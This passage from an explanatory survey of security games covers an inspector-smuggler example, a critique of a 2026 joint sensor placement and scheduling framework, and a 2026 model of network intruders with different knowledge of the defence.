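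The players may also value the places differently. Suppose a smuggler can hide a package in warehouse 1 or warehouse 2, and an inspector can search one of them. If the inspector misses a package in warehouse 1, the smuggler gains 2 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector misses a package in warehouse 2, the smuggler gains 1 and the inspector loses 3. If the inspector searches the right warehouse, both get 0.

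In equilibrium, the inspector searches warehouse 1 with probability 2/3, although it loses less from a miss there. This makes the two warehouses equally attractive to the smuggler, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. The smuggler uses warehouse 1 with probability 3/4, so searching either warehouse is equally valuable to the inspector. As in the flow-tracking game, each side's strategy depends on the other side's payoffs.

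The inspector loses 0.75 on average. By publicly committing to the same search probabilities, the inspector can steer the smuggler to warehouse 1 and reduce the loss to 0.33. An inspector who ignored the smuggler's valuations would search warehouse 2 with probability 3/4. The smuggler would then always use warehouse 1, and the inspector would lose 0.75 even after committing.

### Installing sensors before the game

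Inspectors can carry a drone to another site, but they can only turn a wall-mounted camera, so the defender has to decide where to install the cameras and then how to point them each day. Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, combine the two decisions. For each set of installed sensors, they solve a zero-sum game between a defender who chooses orientations and an intruder who chooses a path. They then look for the set with the best game value.

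The payoff in their game is −ln(miss), where "miss" is the probability that no sensor detects the intruder, given the sensors' orientations and the intruder's path. A sensor with detection probability p adds −ln(1 − p) for each point it covers on the path. Because these contributions are summed, the defender can choose the best orientation for each sensor separately. With ten sensors and four orientations each, the defender checks 40 options instead of about a million combinations.

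The intruder follows a learning rule like the one in RSense. With 50 paths and payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the theoretical bound guarantees an error of at most 0.001 after about 7.8 million rounds, but in simulations the payoffs settled within a few hundred rounds. The bound depends on the number of paths but not the number of sensors, an improvement on the researchers' 2025 algorithm.

However, the game does not measure what they say it measures. They describe its value as the best expected chance of a miss that the defender can guarantee. Maximising the average logarithm is not the same as minimising the average chance of a miss when the defender randomises. Suppose two identical sensors can each point at path 1 or path 2 and detect 90% of the intruders they see:

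| Strategy | Average score on each path | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor on each path | 2.30 | 10% |
| Both on the same path, chosen by coin toss | 2.30 | 50.5% |

The two strategies have the same score, but the algorithm favours the second, which lets five times as many intruders through. Identical sensors compute the same best response to the intruder's current strategy, so they always point the same way unless they break ties differently.

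A defender can avoid this by using the actual chance of a catch as the payoff. For each best response, the defender then chooses one orientation per sensor to maximise a submodular function. The defender can no longer choose each sensor's orientation separately, but the rule of one orientation per sensor forms a matroid, so continuous greedy still reaches 63% of the best value. By the same averaging argument as for RSense, the resulting mixed strategy secures 63% of the game's value, apart from a small error.

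### Why a game's value is only weakly submodular

Let v(S) be the value of the game after the defender has installed the sensors in S. Adding sensors never lowers v, so v is monotone, but it need not be submodular. After the sensors are installed, the intruder chooses the path that is worst for the defender, and a minimum of submodular functions need not be submodular.

In the small example, suppose the sensors at a, b and c have only one orientation and each adds w to the score of each route it watches. Any sensor on its own then has a value of 0, but the sensors at a and b together have a value of w.

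Weak submodularity means that such increases are limited. They are usually measured by the submodularity ratio γ, which also appears in the guarantee for distorted greedy. For a starting set and a group of new items, the sum of the gains from adding each item alone is divided by the gain from adding the whole group, and γ is the smallest such fraction over all starting sets and groups. A monotone function is submodular if and only if this fraction is never below 1. In the example, adding a or b alone gains 0 and adding both gains w, so γ is 0 and greedy selection's guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) is also 0.

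Bhargav and colleagues use an additive measure instead. Their constant ε is the largest amount by which a sensor's gain can increase when the defender starts with more sensors. For a budget of B sensors, they prove that greedy installation achieves at least

½ × [v(O) − (B − 1) × ε],

where O is the best set. If all sensors are identical, the factor ½ becomes 1 − 1/e.

This bound is too weak to be useful with their estimate of ε. For each sensor, let ξ be the highest score it can add on any path. They show that ε is at most twice the sum of the B largest values of ξ. But v(O) is at most that sum, so for two or more sensors the guarantee based on this estimate is negative, although the true value is never negative.

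A better estimate is that ε is at most the largest single ξ, because installing a sensor never lowers the value and raises it by at most ξ. Even with this estimate, a defender with five sensors gets a positive guarantee only if the best set is worth more than four times the largest ξ. No better estimate holds for all games, since ε equals w in the small example. If greedy selection breaks the initial tie in that example by picking c, it ends with a value of 0, although {a, b} is worth w.

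Greedy installation did much better in simulations. Bhargav and colleagues used a grid of 361 cells divided into nine rooms, with 14 possible sensor locations and 50 intruder paths. Each sensor covered three cells in one of four directions and had a detection probability between 0.2 and 0.8. With six available sensors and budgets of one to five, greedy installation averaged 92% of the best value over 50 random cases and matched it in more than half of them. It also scored higher than random installation or random orientations. These results use the logarithmic score, so they do not show how many intruders the sensors would have detected.

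### What the intruder knows

Sensors that stay in place give an intruder time to find them. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) compare intruders who know different amounts about the defence. The intruder is already inside a computer network and moves towards a critical asset along a graph of possible exploits. The defender protects h nodes, where sensors detect the intruder and trigger repairs. The defender doesn't know the intruder's location and treats every non-target node as equally likely.

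The defender returns at random times, and the intruder may take several steps in between. If steps occur at an average rate λ and inspections at a rate λ_D, the chance that the intruder completes n steps before the next inspection is

(λ/(λ + λ_D))^n.

If the intruder moves and the defender inspects at equal rates, an intruder three steps from the asset has a 1/8 chance of reaching it before the next inspection, provided no sensor is in the way. An earlier model, Cut-the-Rope, required the intruder to choose a whole path in advance. The 2026 version lets the intruder choose a new direction at each node. It models these choices as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent step-by-step decisions under uncertainty.

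Kouam and Rass study three kinds of intruder:

- One with perfect knowledge sees which nodes have protection and plans around them.
- One with imperfect knowledge forms beliefs from how often the defender has protected each node in the past. The defender can try to influence these beliefs.
- One with no knowledge treats all possible placements as equally likely.

They tested the model on attack graphs of a network called Unguard and of two industrial robots. They report that optimised placements did significantly better than simple rules, and that a defender who managed the intruder's beliefs well could reduce the disadvantage of being observed.

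The comparison depends on their ruling out random placements, which they consider hard to implement in practice. In the small example with one monitor, hiding a fixed placement can raise the catch rate from 0 to 50%. This happens, for instance, if the monitor is at a and the intruder, who considers all three sites equally likely, tosses a coin between R1 and R4. But the defender can also catch the intruder 50% of the time by tossing a coin between a and b, even if the intruder knows the probabilities. Randomisation may therefore provide part of the benefit attributed to secrecy in the model, as long as the intruder cannot see the day's placement.

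A defender who can predict the intruder's beliefs can exploit them, as in the games with limited surveillance, but Kouam and Rass assume the defender is uncertain about those beliefs. Their defender also receives no alerts before choosing the next placement, so it cannot use earlier detections to infer where the intruder is likely to be.
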